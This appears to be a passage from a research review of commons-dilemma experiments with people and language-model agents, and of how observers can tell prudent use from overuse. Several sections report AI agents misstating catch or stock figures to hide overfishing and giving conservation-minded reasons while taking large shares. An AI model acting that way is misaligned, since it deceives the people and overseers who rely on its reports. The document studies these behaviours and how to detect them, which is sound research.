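*Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons* (Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau, 2008) used a longer game. It put 96 Spanish students into groups of four, with no communication allowed. In each of up to 20 rounds, every student divided 20 points between two projects. Each point put into the first project earned the student two points and removed three from the group's pool. Each point put into the second earned the student one point and added 0.75 to the pool. The game ended early if the pool ran out; otherwise, the group split what remained after round 20.

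Moving a point from the second project to the first therefore earned a student one extra point and reduced the pool by 3.75 points. If the pool lasted to the end, the student's share of that loss was 0.94 points. The student then gained only 0.06 points net, while the group lost 2.75.

Groups started with 2,400, 1,200 or 600 points. The table shows how much each student could put into the first project per round, and the results.

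| Starting pool | Amount that keeps the pool steady | Average that empties the pool in exactly 20 rounds | Groups that ran out early | Average amount taken when the pool held 20 to 30 points per remaining round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 4 | 12 | 4 of 8 | 14.1 |
| 1,200 | 4 | 8 | 4 of 8 | 7.7 |
| 600 | 4 | 6 | 4 of 8 | 6.9 |

Students who started with less took less, but their pools did not last any longer. In all three conditions, the average amount taken stayed close to what would empty the pool by the last round, and half the groups ran out before then. Students in every condition overused the resource, taking more than would have kept the pool steady.

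The last column compares groups that had equally few points left for the remaining rounds. Groups that had started with 2,400 points and used up most of them took about twice as much as groups that had started with 600. Osés-Eraso and colleagues also found that a smaller pool led students to take less, but a drop in the pool during one round led them to take more in the next. In one of their estimates, a drop of 100 points was associated with each student taking three more points.

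People seem to respond worse to shortages they cause themselves, although habit could explain much of this result. The researchers assigned the starting pools at random, but how far a pool then fell depended entirely on what the group had just taken. The groups that depleted a large pool were therefore already heavy users, and the result may mainly show that they kept taking a lot.

### Why the studies disagree

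Other experiments have found that scarcity makes people less cooperative. *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas* (Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau, 2015) reports an experiment in which Ethiopian villagers harvested trees from an imaginary communal forest. Those who faced scarcity cooperated less, and men in particular overharvested. Groups that started with more trees seemed more likely to develop a habit of matching one another's restraint. Policies legitimized by an election increased cooperation whether trees were scarce or plentiful.

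In both experiments some groups started with less, so the source of the scarcity can't explain why these results differ from those of the Spanish students. One possible reason is that groups can take less without cooperating more, since a smaller harvest can still be too large for a scarcer resource.

In *Does Scarcity Exacerbate the Tragedy of the Commons?*, Maldonado and Moreno-Sánchez (2009) ran a fishing game with Colombian fishers. At the game's Nash equilibrium, no player can earn more by changing only their own catch. The fishers' catches were below this level when fish were plentiful and above it when fish were scarce. The excess catch hurt the group and reduced the fishers' own earnings, but management rules corrected it.

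However, fishing cost more when the stock was low, which reduced the equilibrium catch. The fishers could therefore have caught fewer fish than before and still exceeded it. If the equilibrium catch under abundance was already the most the rules allowed, they could exceed it only when fish were scarce. The fishers' own catches also caused the scarcity, so the cause and the amount of scarcity changed together.

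Experiments in which the experimenter changes the resource avoid this last difficulty. In *Exogenous degradation in the commons*, Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas (2015) had rural Colombians play ten rounds with the same amount of the resource. They then reduced it mildly or strongly, and restored it in some groups. People responded to strong reductions by taking more, whether the reduction came all at once or in steps. A related working paper, *Does Water Scarcity Lead to Overuse?* (2011), describes users who cut back, though it took them some time.

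Groups whose resource shrank and then recovered did not return to their old harvest level. They took more than groups whose resource had never changed, even though both had the same amount available by then, so the earlier shortage probably changed how people behaved.

Lindahl, Schill and Jarungrattanapong (2021), in *The role of resource dependency for sharing increasingly scarce resources*, changed regrowth instead of the stock. The participants were 82 groups of four Thai fishers, who could talk freely. After up to six rounds, the researchers reset the stock to 50 fish and told 56 of the groups that environmental changes had slowed reproduction. The slowdown was either moderate or severe, and these groups could work out which after one round.

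About half the groups came from communities where people could also earn money outside fishing, such as on plantations or in tourism. In the first round after the news, these groups left about six more fish in the water than similar groups that had not heard it. In communities that depended on fishing, the difference was only about one fish, though this contrast between the two kinds of community could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The table shows the average number of fish left after each harvest over the whole second stage, calculated from the published estimates.

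| Community | No change in regrowth | Moderate slowdown | Severe slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ways to earn money | 18.0 | 22.2 | 20.1 |
| Dependent on fishing | 23.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |

Lindahl and colleagues conclude that the dependent fishers exploited the stock more aggressively under a moderate slowdown (p = 0.016), but that both kinds of community were cautious under a severe one. The stock figures also allow a milder reading, in which the dependent fishers cut their catches under the moderate slowdown, but not by enough to keep the stock steady. When regrowth slows, a group has to catch less just to maintain the stock, so the groups facing a severe slowdown must have cut their catches substantially.

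The severity of a shortage alone doesn't explain why these experiments had different results. Elinor Ostrom suggested that people hold back when a resource first becomes scarce, then take more as the shortage gets worse. That fits the Colombian results of Blanco and colleagues, but not those of the Thai fishers, who had trouble with the moderate slowdown and coped with the severe one. The Thai groups may have been cautious because they could talk to each other, since the Spanish students, who could not, often ran out of the resource. But none of these studies compared groups that could talk with groups that could not under the same shortage.

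### When scarcity comes first

The order in which people experience scarcity and plenty also matters. Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015), in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*, put 320 Colombian farmers into groups of five along an imaginary irrigation canal. The first farmer took as much water as they wanted, then the second chose from what was left, and so on. Half the farmers played four rounds with 20 units of water, then four with 60, then four with 100. The other half had the same amounts in reverse order.

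When 100 units were available, the first farmer on the canal took a share about 14 percentage points larger if the scarce rounds had come first. For the next three farmers, the increase was 18 points. As a result, the last farmer got no water in 82% of the 100-unit rounds when the scarce rounds had come first, compared with 56% when the plentiful rounds had come first.

Practice could explain part of this, since one set of farmers played the 100-unit rounds at the start and the other at the end. The 60-unit rounds are a fairer comparison because they always came in the middle. In those rounds, the three middle farmers again took a larger share after scarcity, by about nine points (p = 0.05). The difference for the first farmer was similar but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

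Pfaff and colleagues suggest that farmers who had left little for others during the shortage later justified this by caring less about them. The experiment can't confirm this. It also measures generosity rather than conservation, because what the farmers took in one round did not affect the supply in later rounds.

### Habit and uncertainty

Some people respond so weakly to changes in a resource that the cause of the change may hardly matter. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures*, Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues (2020) had 16 Chinese and 15 Spanish groups of six log a virtual forest for 50 rounds. Each player chose how many days a week to work. The forest started with 400 trees, was most productive at about 151, and stopped regrowing below 100. Players could see the number of trees but didn't know these thresholds.

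Only one group from each country finished near the most productive level, and all the others had too few trees left. Seven Spanish groups and one Chinese group fell below 100 trees, and six more Chinese groups were still losing trees at the end. No overused forest showed signs of recovery.

Players' choices in the previous five rounds predicted their next choice much better than the number of trees did. Jusup and colleagues describe this as near blindness to the state of the resource. Part of the effect came from the software, which repeated a player's last choice if they entered nothing within 30 seconds. These automatic repeats made up 14.3% of the Chinese players' decisions and 4.5% of the Spanish players'. The number of trees also changed gradually, so even an attentive player might have chosen similar amounts of work from one round to the next.

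The players did respond somewhat to scarcity, but differently in the two countries. As trees became scarcer, Spanish players tended to work less and Chinese players tended to work more. A day's work brought in fewer trees as the forest thinned, so the Chinese players may have been trying to keep their harvests steady. Similarly, the total catch of some language-model groups in Rehm's fishery barely changed as the lake lost capacity.

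Players may also overuse a resource because they don't know how much there is. In *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty* (Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell, 2025), 83 pairs shared a pool that refilled only if they took no more than half of it. Some pairs knew that the pool held 100 units, while others knew only that it held between 80 and 120.

Players who knew the pool's size took 30 units each on average, and those who did not took 39, counting only the rounds up to and including the first in which a pair took too much. The safe amounts were 25 each from a pool of 100 and 30 each from a pool of 120, so an average of 39 was too high even for the largest possible pool. Whether the players knew each other made no significant difference. The players earned no money for their points, which may have made them more careless.

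Players in both conditions took much less once the pool stopped refilling, about 10 units each in one condition and 12 in the other. Spencer and colleagues suggest this may reflect a moral response to the damage. But less than half the pool was left by then, so players would have had to take less even if they didn't care about saving it.

### What a test of AI agents would have to copy

Researchers would have to give AI agents and people the same loss, and vary only what they know about its cause, to find out whether both respond to the cause of scarcity in the same way. None of the AI experiments described so far has done this. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues came closest by testing agents with both deleted apples and greedy visitors. But the two kinds of loss differed in size and timing, and the agents could see the visitors and respond to them. The later comparison of people with GPT-4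 agents varied how many apples disappeared and how often, but not the cause of their disappearance.

Researchers could run a suitable test with GovSim's lake. Suppose five agents each take ten tons from a full lake, the lake refills to 100 tons, and the program then removes 40 tons. The safe catch is now six tons each, whatever the agents believe caused the loss. The program could tell some groups that disease killed the fish, tell others that overfishing caused the loss, and give the rest no explanation.

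The false explanation would have to fit everything else the agents know. An agent could add up the five published catches of ten tons and see that overfishing had not caused the loss, so the program would have to hide individual catches and report that the group took 70 tons instead of 50. A catch of 70 tons would leave 30, which would double to the 60 now in the lake. An agent that took ten tons would then conclude that the other four had taken 15 each.

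Researchers could also report overfishing without deceiving human participants. They could let one set of groups fish a lake down to 60 tons, then give new groups lakes of that size and tell them what the previous users did. However, the new groups would be blaming strangers rather than their own members.

To copy the full design of Rutte and colleagues, the test would also need lakes that unexpectedly gain fish, with the same explanations. It could also include groups that go through a loss and then a recovery, because the results of Blanco and colleagues and of Pfaff and colleagues suggest that earlier scarcity affects how people use a resource when it is later plentiful. People and AI agents would need the same instructions, view of the stock and chance to talk. Both would also need matching groups whose lake never changes, because habits alone could make their catches differ.

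## Can an observer tell prudence from overuse by looking at catches and stocks?

An observer who sees only the stock often can't tell overuse from bad luck, because a large catch and poor regrowth can leave the same number of fish. Full catch records show how much the group took, but whether that was too much depends on the benchmark, and a prudent group and a careless one get the same score on some common measures.

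### When only the stock is visible

Suppose a lake is at its full capacity of 100 tons of fish, and the group should take 50. The remaining fish normally double, but in a poor month they multiply by only 1.6. The observer initially believes there is a 10% chance that the group took 60 tons instead of 50 and, independently, a 30% chance of a poor month.

| Group's catch | Growth factor | Probability | Stock next month |
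|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 63% | 100 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 27% | 80 |
| 60 | 2 | 7% | 80 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 3% | 64 |

If the lake holds 80 tons the next month, either the group took too much or regrowth was poor, but not both. The probability that the group took too much is

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21.

The low stock raises the observer's estimate of the chance of overuse from 10% to 21%, but poor regrowth is still almost four times as likely. The result depends heavily on how common poor months are. If only 5% of months were poor, the same 80 tons would mean a 68% chance of overuse.

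Watching for longer helps if poor months come at random. Suppose the group always takes either half the stock or 60% of it, with a 10% prior probability that it takes 60%. If the stock shrinks by a fifth three months in a row, the probability that the group takes 60% rises to 59%, because three consecutive poor months are unlikely.

If growth has slowed permanently, more months of the same record don't help the observer tell prudence from overuse. Leaving 40% of the fish each month to double and leaving 50% to multiply by 1.6 both reduce a stock of 100 tons to 80, then 64, then about 51. The observer would still put the chance of overuse at 21% after three months. A lasting resource shift is therefore harder to distinguish from overuse than a spell of bad luck is.

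The stock is even less informative when growth varies widely. In Faulkner and colleagues' fishery, the growth factor ranges from 1 to 3. Suppose a member who can't see the catches again starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the group took 60 tons instead of 50. A drop in the stock from 100 tons to 80 would raise that probability only to 12%, since either catch could easily lead to a stock of 80 tons.

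### Punishing without proof

Members of a group may have to act on evidence this weak. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the other firms produce. The price falls when a firm secretly produces more, but also when demand is weak.

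In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, every firm spends a fixed number of periods producing as much as it would without an agreement, then returns to the agreed output. At that output, a firm's gain from producing slightly more equals its expected loss from the higher risk of a price war.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. The firms then punish one another even though they all know nobody cheated. If they ignored the low price, the threat of punishment would not be credible and each firm would have a reason to cheat.

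The lake example shows the trade-off in choosing what triggers punishment. Suppose one fisher can secretly gain ten tons by cheating, leaving aside its share of the later losses. If the group punishes everyone whenever the lake is less than full, cheating raises the chance of punishment from 30% to 100%. Making each fisher lose just over 14 tons is then enough to deter cheating, but an honest group also suffers that loss after every poor month. If the group punishes only when the stock is below 80 tons, an honest group is never punished. But a cheat is then punished only 30% of the time, so the loss has to be more than 33 tons.

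An outside observer could easily misread such a punishment. Green and Porter argue that repeated price wars may hold a cartel together, contrary to the common view that they show firms trying and failing to form one. In a fishery, a spell of heavy fishing after a bad season could likewise be part of an agreement that keeps catches low the rest of the time. They also note that firms give up some profit in normal periods to make price wars rarer or shorter. A fishing group might allow catches slightly above the ideal for the same reason, so a small, steady excess isn't necessarily cheating.

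*Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Harvesting in a Stochastic Sequential Fishery* (Laukkanen, 2000) applied the idea to salmon in the northern Baltic. An offshore fleet fishes first, and an inshore fleet then catches salmon on their way to spawn. The offshore fleet can't see how many spawning fish the inshore fleet leaves, only the size of the next generation, which varies randomly by up to 50% in either direction. If too few young fish appear, both fleets fish without restraint for several years.

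In the main case, the punishments last between 2 and 11 years, but the chance that one begins after a given year of cooperation is only 0.02% to 0.35%. The trigger is just above the number of young fish expected in the worst natural year, so bad luck alone hardly ever sets it off. The trigger would also miss most cheating, since the chance of punishment would rise to only about 6% a year if the inshore fleet secretly caught enough to reduce the average number of young fish by 10%.

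When the random variation reached 60% in either direction, Laukkanen found no agreement that both fleets would keep. Measuring the spawning stock could sustain cooperation even with large variation. The offshore fleet would benefit from this, but the inshore fleet generally did better when nobody could observe how many fish it left.

Even when growth is certain, observers may not know whom to blame for overuse. In *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006), users see the stock before and after each harvest, so they know the total catch but not who took what. If the total is too high, they know that someone cheated, but they can only punish everyone. They do this by all overharvesting for one period, at a loss, before cooperating again. An observer who judged each user by its catch in that period would blame the whole group for one member's cheating.

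### Inspectors who never accuse the innocent

A group can also employ inspectors. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models 1,000 users of a pool that holds up to 1,000 units and regrows logistically. Each user's legal share is proportional to the stock and reaches 0.5 units per unit of time when the pool is full. Violators take 50% more than their share. Inspectors catch a violator with some probability and impose a fine, and users gradually switch to whichever behavior has the higher payoff.

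In one example, inspectors catch half the violators and fine them 0.5 units, so the average fine per violation is 0.25. A violator gains at most 0.25, and only when the pool is full, so in time everyone obeys the law. Whether obedience saves the pool depends on the pool's growth rate.

| Growth rate | Chance of catching a violator | Users who obey in the long run | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|
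| 0.6 | 50% | All | 167 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 84% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 50% | All | 0 |

With a growth rate of 0.3, the stock can grow by at most 30% per unit of time, but the legal shares add up to half the stock over the same period. The users empty the pool, yet an inspector would find perfect compliance, because the law adjusts to the size of the stock but not to how fast it grows. Halving the growth rate did far more damage than cutting the effectiveness of inspections to a tenth.

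*Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (He, Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) added reports from other users. In its model, people choose whether to contribute to a shared pool, and contributors can report those who don't. Contributors are more likely to report when their own income has fallen. Under the published formula, the probability that a contributor reports is usually 88% after losing one unit of income, 50% after no change and 12% after gaining one.

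A drought would presumably cause more reports in such a group, since incomes would fall even if nobody behaved worse. In the model, these reports can't hurt an honest user, because only people who failed to contribute pay fines. Chen and Szolnoki make the same assumption about their inspectors. In both models, then, an inspector can miss a violation but can't mistake bad luck for one, and that mistake is the main danger when a resource changes.

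### When the observer sees every catch

GovSim's public catches give an observer much better evidence. If 50 tons were left and the lake now holds 80, the stock must have grown by a factor of 1.6. A full lake is less informative because growth beyond its capacity doesn't show up in the stock. The observer still needs a measure that distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

Suppose something other than fishing changes the stock in GovSim's lake, and the five agents respond in one of four ways.

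| Response | Change in stock | Each agent's catch | Most each could safely take | Fish left | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent cut | 100 to 60 | 10 to 6 | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| Cut that is too small | 100 to 60 | 10 to 8 | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| Prudent increase | 60 to 100 | 6 to 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Increase that is too large | 60 to 80 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 30 | 60 |

The next table shows how the new catches would rate on several measures. The undisturbed lake in the last row starts every month with 100 tons.

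| Measure | Prudent cut | Cut that is too small | Prudent increase | Increase that is too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 10 tons each | Within quota | Within quota | Within quota | Within quota |
| Fixed quota of 6 tons each | Within quota | Over quota | Over quota | Over quota |
| GovSim's over-usage formula, as printed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of agents taking more than a fifth of the current safe catch | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
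| Shortfall below the most productive stock | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Next month's stock, compared with an undisturbed lake | 60% | 40% | 100% | 60% |

A fixed quota works as a test for overuse only at the stock level it was designed for. An observer using a quota of 10 tons would miss both cases of overuse, and one using a quota of 6 tons would mistake the prudent increase for overuse.

The shortfall measure works like the reserve gap in the energy game. The fish stock in this lake grows fastest when 50 tons are left, so leaving 30 is a shortfall of 40%. The agents that cut back prudently score the same as those that increased their catch too much, because both left 30 tons. If disease had reduced the stock to 40 tons, the shortfall would be 20% even if nobody fished. The measure shows how much the stock needs to recover, but it includes losses that the agents did not cause.

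The resilience score has the same weakness because it compares each group's stock with that of an undisturbed lake, and both groups end up with 60% of that stock. A fairer comparison would use a lake with the same disturbance and a group that takes exactly the safe catch. The prudent cut would then score 100% and the excessive increase 75%, because a careful group in the second case would have kept its 80 tons.

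Of these measures, only the comparison with an equal share of the current safe catch gets all four cases right. It can still be wrong when agents take unequal amounts. If one agent takes 14 tons from a full lake and the other four take 9 each, the total is a safe 50 tons, but the measure flags the first agent. That agent's larger share may be unfair to the others, but it isn't evidence of overuse.

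The measure also assumes that next month's lake will resemble this month's. Just before a known fall in capacity, agents can safely catch more than usual. If five agents shared that larger catch equally, the measure would flag all of them for overuse.

### GovSim's over-usage measure

Piatti and colleagues define over-usage as the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainable limit. Their formula is

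over-usage = (number of catches for which rᵢ(t) > f(t)) / (N × m),

where rᵢ(t) is agent i's catch in month t, N is the number of agents and m is the number of months survived. However, they define f(t) as the most that can be taken from the resource in total, which is 50 tons for a full lake. As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with the whole group's limit.

If five agents take 15 tons each from a full lake, they take 75 tons and halve the next month's stock. Over-usage is zero because no single catch exceeds 50 tons. If the limit were an equal share of 10 tons, over-usage would be 100%.

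The published results don't fit either version. Since two agents can't both take more than half of the same stock, the printed formula can flag at most one catch in five, or 20%. But Piatti and colleagues report 38.7% for Llama-3-70B, whose groups always used up the whole resource in the first month. A limit of 10 units each would flag more than 80% of those groups' catches, because the five agents shared the 100 units so evenly, with an average equality score of 90.7%.

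The reported percentages must therefore come from some other calculation, or from something other than the amounts agents received. The notation may also be imprecise. The universalization hint is a warning to agents about what will happen if "everyone takes more than f(t)", which is useful only if f(t) is a limit for each agent.

This uncertainty also affects later work, because Curvo and colleagues use the same measure and refer to the original paper for the formula. The percentages may still be useful for comparing conditions within a study. For example, Piatti and colleagues report 15.7% for groups with a greedy newcomer and 10.8% for groups without one. But the first figure does not necessarily mean that 15.7% of catches exceeded a fair share.

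Even a corrected formula would count violations without measuring their size. Five agents that each take 11 tons from a full lake would score 100%, as would five that take 20 each. The first group would have 90 tons the next month and the second would have none. Reporting how many tons the group took above the limit would distinguish the two groups.

### Labels that depend on the state

In an orchard, picking an apple can be harmless or destructive depending on where the agent picks it. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* therefore scores each picked apple by the number of other apples within two squares, from zero for an isolated apple up to a maximum of three.

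This label works for all four responses when the change is a loss or recovery of apples. After a loss, an agent that moves to fuller patches keeps a high score per apple. An agent that picks more slowly but still takes isolated apples gets a low score, even though its harvest has fallen. When the orchard recovers, an agent can pick more without lowering its score per apple, as long as it doesn't strip the patches.

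The researchers rate an agent by a weighted sum of the scores for the apples it has picked, with more weight on recent ones. An agent that picks nothing gets zero, and so does one that picks only isolated apples, which is the most destructive kind of picking. An observer who used this sum to judge a cutback could confuse the two. Using the average score per apple together with the number of apples picked would avoid this.

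The label is also accurate only while the growth rule stays roughly the same. If a drought stopped regrowth wherever fewer than five apples remained, picking an apple with three neighbors would still get the top score, even though no apple would regrow there.

The same researchers also trained a neural network to evaluate actions without being given a rule. It estimates how much an action changes the future rewards another agent can expect. In a simple game where taking the other player's coin costs that player two points, the network scored such actions −0.35 on average and harmless actions close to zero.

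A learned label like this could work in games where nobody knows the right rule, but it can miss habitual overuse because the network's expectations already take into account how the agent usually behaves. If an agent always strips patches, stripping another one is no worse than expected and scores about zero. After a resource shift, the estimates would also reflect the old conditions until the network learned the new ones.

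### Harm, reasonableness and intent

Some disagreements about overuse come from treating three separate questions as one: whether a catch did harm, whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew, and whether the agent meant to exploit the others.

To judge whether a catch did harm, an observer needs to know the stock, every agent's catch, the true growth rule and a benchmark. If one agent takes 15 tons from a full lake of 100 tons while the other four take 10 each, 45 tons remain and grow to 90. If that agent had taken 10 tons, the lake would have refilled, so its extra 5 tons reduced the next month's stock by 10. If the others had taken only 5 tons each, 65 tons would have remained and the lake would have refilled, so the same 15-ton catch would not have reduced the next month's stock.

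In a simulation, researchers can precisely measure how one agent's catch affects the next stock by reducing that catch and recalculating. Outside a simulation, an observer has to estimate the growth rule, and an error in that estimate could lead them to mistake prudence for overuse, or the reverse.

To judge whether a catch was reasonable, the observer also needs to know what the agents could see when they chose it. In the example at the start of this section, if a group takes 50 tons just before growth unexpectedly falls to 1.6, the stock drops because the safe catch at that rate was only 37.5 tons. But the agents had good reason to expect the fish to double, so their choice was reasonable even though it did harm.

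A month later, the judgement may change. Agents that can see all the catches can work out that growth was 1.6. If they also know that the slowdown will last, they should take no more than 30 of the remaining 80 tons, and taking 40 would be hard to defend. Agents that can't see the others' catches might reasonably suspect cheating rather than slower growth. So the observer needs to know the agents' instructions, the information they received each month and any memory they kept, as well as the true state of the lake.

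Intent is the hardest thing to judge from catches. Suppose an agent takes 20 tons from a full lake shared by five agents. It may have mistakenly divided the whole stock equally, as GPT-4o-mini agents did in the fishery of Curvo and colleagues. It may expect the others to take too much and want to get its share first. It may be following an instruction to maximize its own profit, like the newcomer that Piatti and colleagues added to their groups. Or it may be carrying out a punishment that protects the group's agreement, like those Green and Porter describe.

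To separate these explanations, an observer needs evidence about what the agent expected the others to do and whether it would have chosen differently if its catch had not hurt them. A long record of catches can help a little. An agent that takes less once the others have shown restraint was probably not trying to exploit them. One that takes more each time they cut back is more suspicious, but an agent trying to keep the total catch at 50 tons would do the same.

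None of these measures has a known error rate. Piatti and colleagues and *Learning Reciprocity* do not report how often an observer using their labels would misjudge an agent, and the two inspection models assume that false accusations never occur. Researchers could measure the errors by secretly slowing the resource's growth in some runs and telling some agents to overharvest in others. An observer would then try to tell the two kinds of run apart using only the catches and stocks.

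Such a test would have to report missed overuse and false accusations separately, along with how common overuse was. If one group in ten overharvested, and an observer correctly classified 90% of those groups and 90% of the other groups, half of the observer's accusations would be wrong.

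## Do agents' messages, stated reasons or replayed decisions help an observer?

Messages and stated reasons can show an observer what an agent knew or had agreed to, but they are weak evidence of why it took a particular catch. Researchers get better evidence by replaying the decision, which means putting the agent back in the same situation with one fact changed and seeing whether its choice changes.

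### What agents tell one another

GovSim agents talk after each harvest, once everyone's catches are public. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort their utterances into eight kinds. Three dealt with information (sharing facts, pointing out a problem, proposing a solution) and three with negotiation (persuading, seeking consensus, disagreeing). The other two were excusing one's own behavior and punishing someone else's. In the detailed results, 54% of utterances were negotiation, 45% were information, and 1% were excuses or punishment.

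One of the researchers also labeled 100 random utterances by hand and agreed with the model on 72% of them. That is good enough for a rough picture of the conversations, but it hardly tests the labels for excuses and punishment, the two kinds of utterance that matter most for spotting overuse. If only 1% of utterances are of either kind, a sample of 100 contains about one.

Piatti and colleagues also noticed that an agent that caught more fish than the others usually avoided the subject instead of asking for a larger share. The agent may have stayed silent because it knew it had taken too much, or because it saw nothing wrong with its catch and so had no reason to mention it. If, for example, 80% of agents that overharvest avoid the subject and 40% of the rest do too, silence would raise an observer's estimate of the chance of overharvesting from 10% to only 18%.

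Messages are more useful when they contain a commitment. If five agents agree to take six tons each from a lake of 60 tons and one of them then takes 12, it must have known the limit. Without the agreement, the agent might have taken 12 because it divided the whole stock by five.

### False reports

In the elections simulation of Faulkner and colleagues, the leader's report is the other agents' only source for the catch figures, and they also rely on it for the number of fish left. A leader can misstate the figures to make its policy look successful or to hide its own overfishing. Rival candidates can challenge the report, and the true figures for earlier months become available later.

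Random growth makes such a lie hard to detect from the stock. Suppose a group takes 60 tons from a full lake of 100 tons, but the leader reports 40. The growth factor is between 1 and 3, so the 60 tons supposedly left could become anything from 60 to 100. Only a stock below 60 would expose the lie, and this happens a quarter of the time, when the 40 tons really left grow by a factor of less than 1.5. If the fish always doubled, the lie would be obvious because the lake would hold 80 tons instead of the expected 100.

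The tone of a leader's messages may reveal more than the figures it gives. Faulkner and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how cooperative leaders sounded. Under honest instructions, leaders with a prosocial personality scored 0.71 and competitive ones 0.36. In one set of GPT-4o groups, the competitive leaders also took more than twice as many fish. But the prompts assigned these personalities, which could have shaped both the tone and the catches. Tone might reveal less about agents without assigned personalities.

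A false stock figure can mislead an observer even more than a false catch figure, because the benchmark for overuse depends on the stock. In Borah's game, four agents sharing a pool of $120 can safely take $15 each. If the powerful agent announces a pool of $72, the safe share appears to be $9, and an agent that takes $15 seems to be overusing the pool. The false announcements were off by an average of $17 for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models, and $120 for o4-mini, the least accurate.

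Anyone who knows the previous pool and all the harvests can check an announcement by doubling what was left. When Borah tested this skill separately, o4-mini judged every announcement correctly, while GPT-4o-mini judged only 6% correctly. But the check works only while the growth rule stays the same. If growth has just slowed, an honest announcement will be lower than the calculated figure, and the agent making it will appear to be lying.

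### Stated reasons

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not show what caused their choice. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a model's written reasoning to predict how it will answer a changed version of the same question. In one example, the model described a location as important in its reasoning, but its answer to the changed question suggested that it had barely relied on the location. After training, the model gave a reason that fit both answers better.

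*RFEval* (2026) inserts a flawed argument into the model's reasoning instead of changing the question. If the model follows the flaw to a wrong answer or openly corrects it, its response can count as faithful. If it corrects the flaw silently, the response counts as unfaithful because the written argument no longer explains the answer. An agent's stated reasoning can therefore be faithful even when it is wrong, and it can fail to explain a sensible choice.

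Evidence from shared-resource games is mixed. Borah had two people label 360 samples of agents' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic, and their labels agreed closely. In the version where a "king" could take everything left in the pool, the labels usually fit the results. GPT-4o's kings gave prosocial reasons in 90% of the samples, and all their pools survived. GPT-5's kings gave individualistic reasons in 75%, and none of their pools survived. But Llama-3.3-70B's kings gave prosocial reasons in 57%, and their pools all collapsed after two rounds. Some of these kings wrote about balancing extraction with conservation and then took $60.

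GPT-4o's stated reasons changed when its behavior did. In the eleventh round, a king wrote about keeping the pool sustainable and took about $15. In the twelfth and last round, it wrote that sustainability no longer mattered and took about $75. An observer who read these reasons would have understood the jump. But the approaching end of the game could have caused both the new reason and the larger harvest, without the reason affecting the harvest.

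In a test by Rehm, agents voted on a law to remove a member from a fishery and recorded whether the law raised an ethical concern. They reported a concern on more than 90% of ballots in all twelve versions of the prompt. Yet when the lake could not feed everyone, their approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one added note. An agent's reported concern would therefore have been almost no help in predicting its vote.

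Suppose five agents share a full lake of 100 tons, and the growth factor rises from 1.5 to 2. Each agent's equal share of the safe catch rises from six tons (rounded down) to ten. One agent raises its catch from six tons to 15 and calls this an adjustment to better regrowth. An observer can check that growth improved and that the agent could have known, but the explanation justifies only four of the nine extra tons.

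Even if the agent had taken exactly ten tons, its explanation could be true of the lake without being the reason for the increase. The agent might have taken more because the others had cut back, or because the last month was near. Researchers can test the explanation by changing only the growth rate. If better regrowth was the reason, the agent should then stay at about six tons.

### Replaying a decision

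To replay a decision, researchers save everything the agent received before its choice, including its instructions, its memory and the state of the lake. They change one fact and ask the model to choose again. A model can give different answers to identical text, so they run both versions many times and compare the averages. This requires access to the model and its full prompt, which an outside observer often lacks.

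Researchers can also write the agents' history themselves, as Ezaki and colleagues did for the first rounds of their server experiment. Every group had the same history, so the researchers could trace differences in what the agents did next to the success record that only some groups saw.

Rehm's voting test changed a single note and kept the law, the lake and the form of the ballot the same. In a related test, agents approved a removal 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Presentation can therefore matter a great deal. If a replay changes both the stock and the layout of a report, an observer could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

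### Asking agents about ten situations

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) asked agents directly how their use of a shared supply would depend on what others took. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and analysis plan before the full experiment.

Groups of four agents shared a buffer, or store of materials, that began with 200 units and could hold 300. Each agent could request up to 36 units per round for eight rounds. After each round's requests, the store regained 20% of the missing amount if the group had requested less than half the stock, and 10% otherwise. The 540 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro, with 60 agents per model in each of three versions of the experiment.

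In the first version, the instructions said that materials served an agent's region for that round only. In the second, each agent had a reserve of 50 units. Its requests added to the reserve, an operating cost of 20 units was deducted every round, and an agent whose reserve reached zero left the game permanently. To last eight rounds, an agent had to request at least 13.75 units a round on average. The third version didn't mention what happened to the materials.

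After the last round, each remaining agent stated how much it would request if the others requested an average of 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36 units. The table compares the first two versions.

| Model | Effect of having a reserve on requests when others take little | Agents whose reserve ran out | Agents that would take less as others take more, without a reserve | The same, with a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
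| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No clear change | 13 of 60 | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.1 units lower | 15 of 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 8.8 units lower | 19 of 60 | 95% | 51% |

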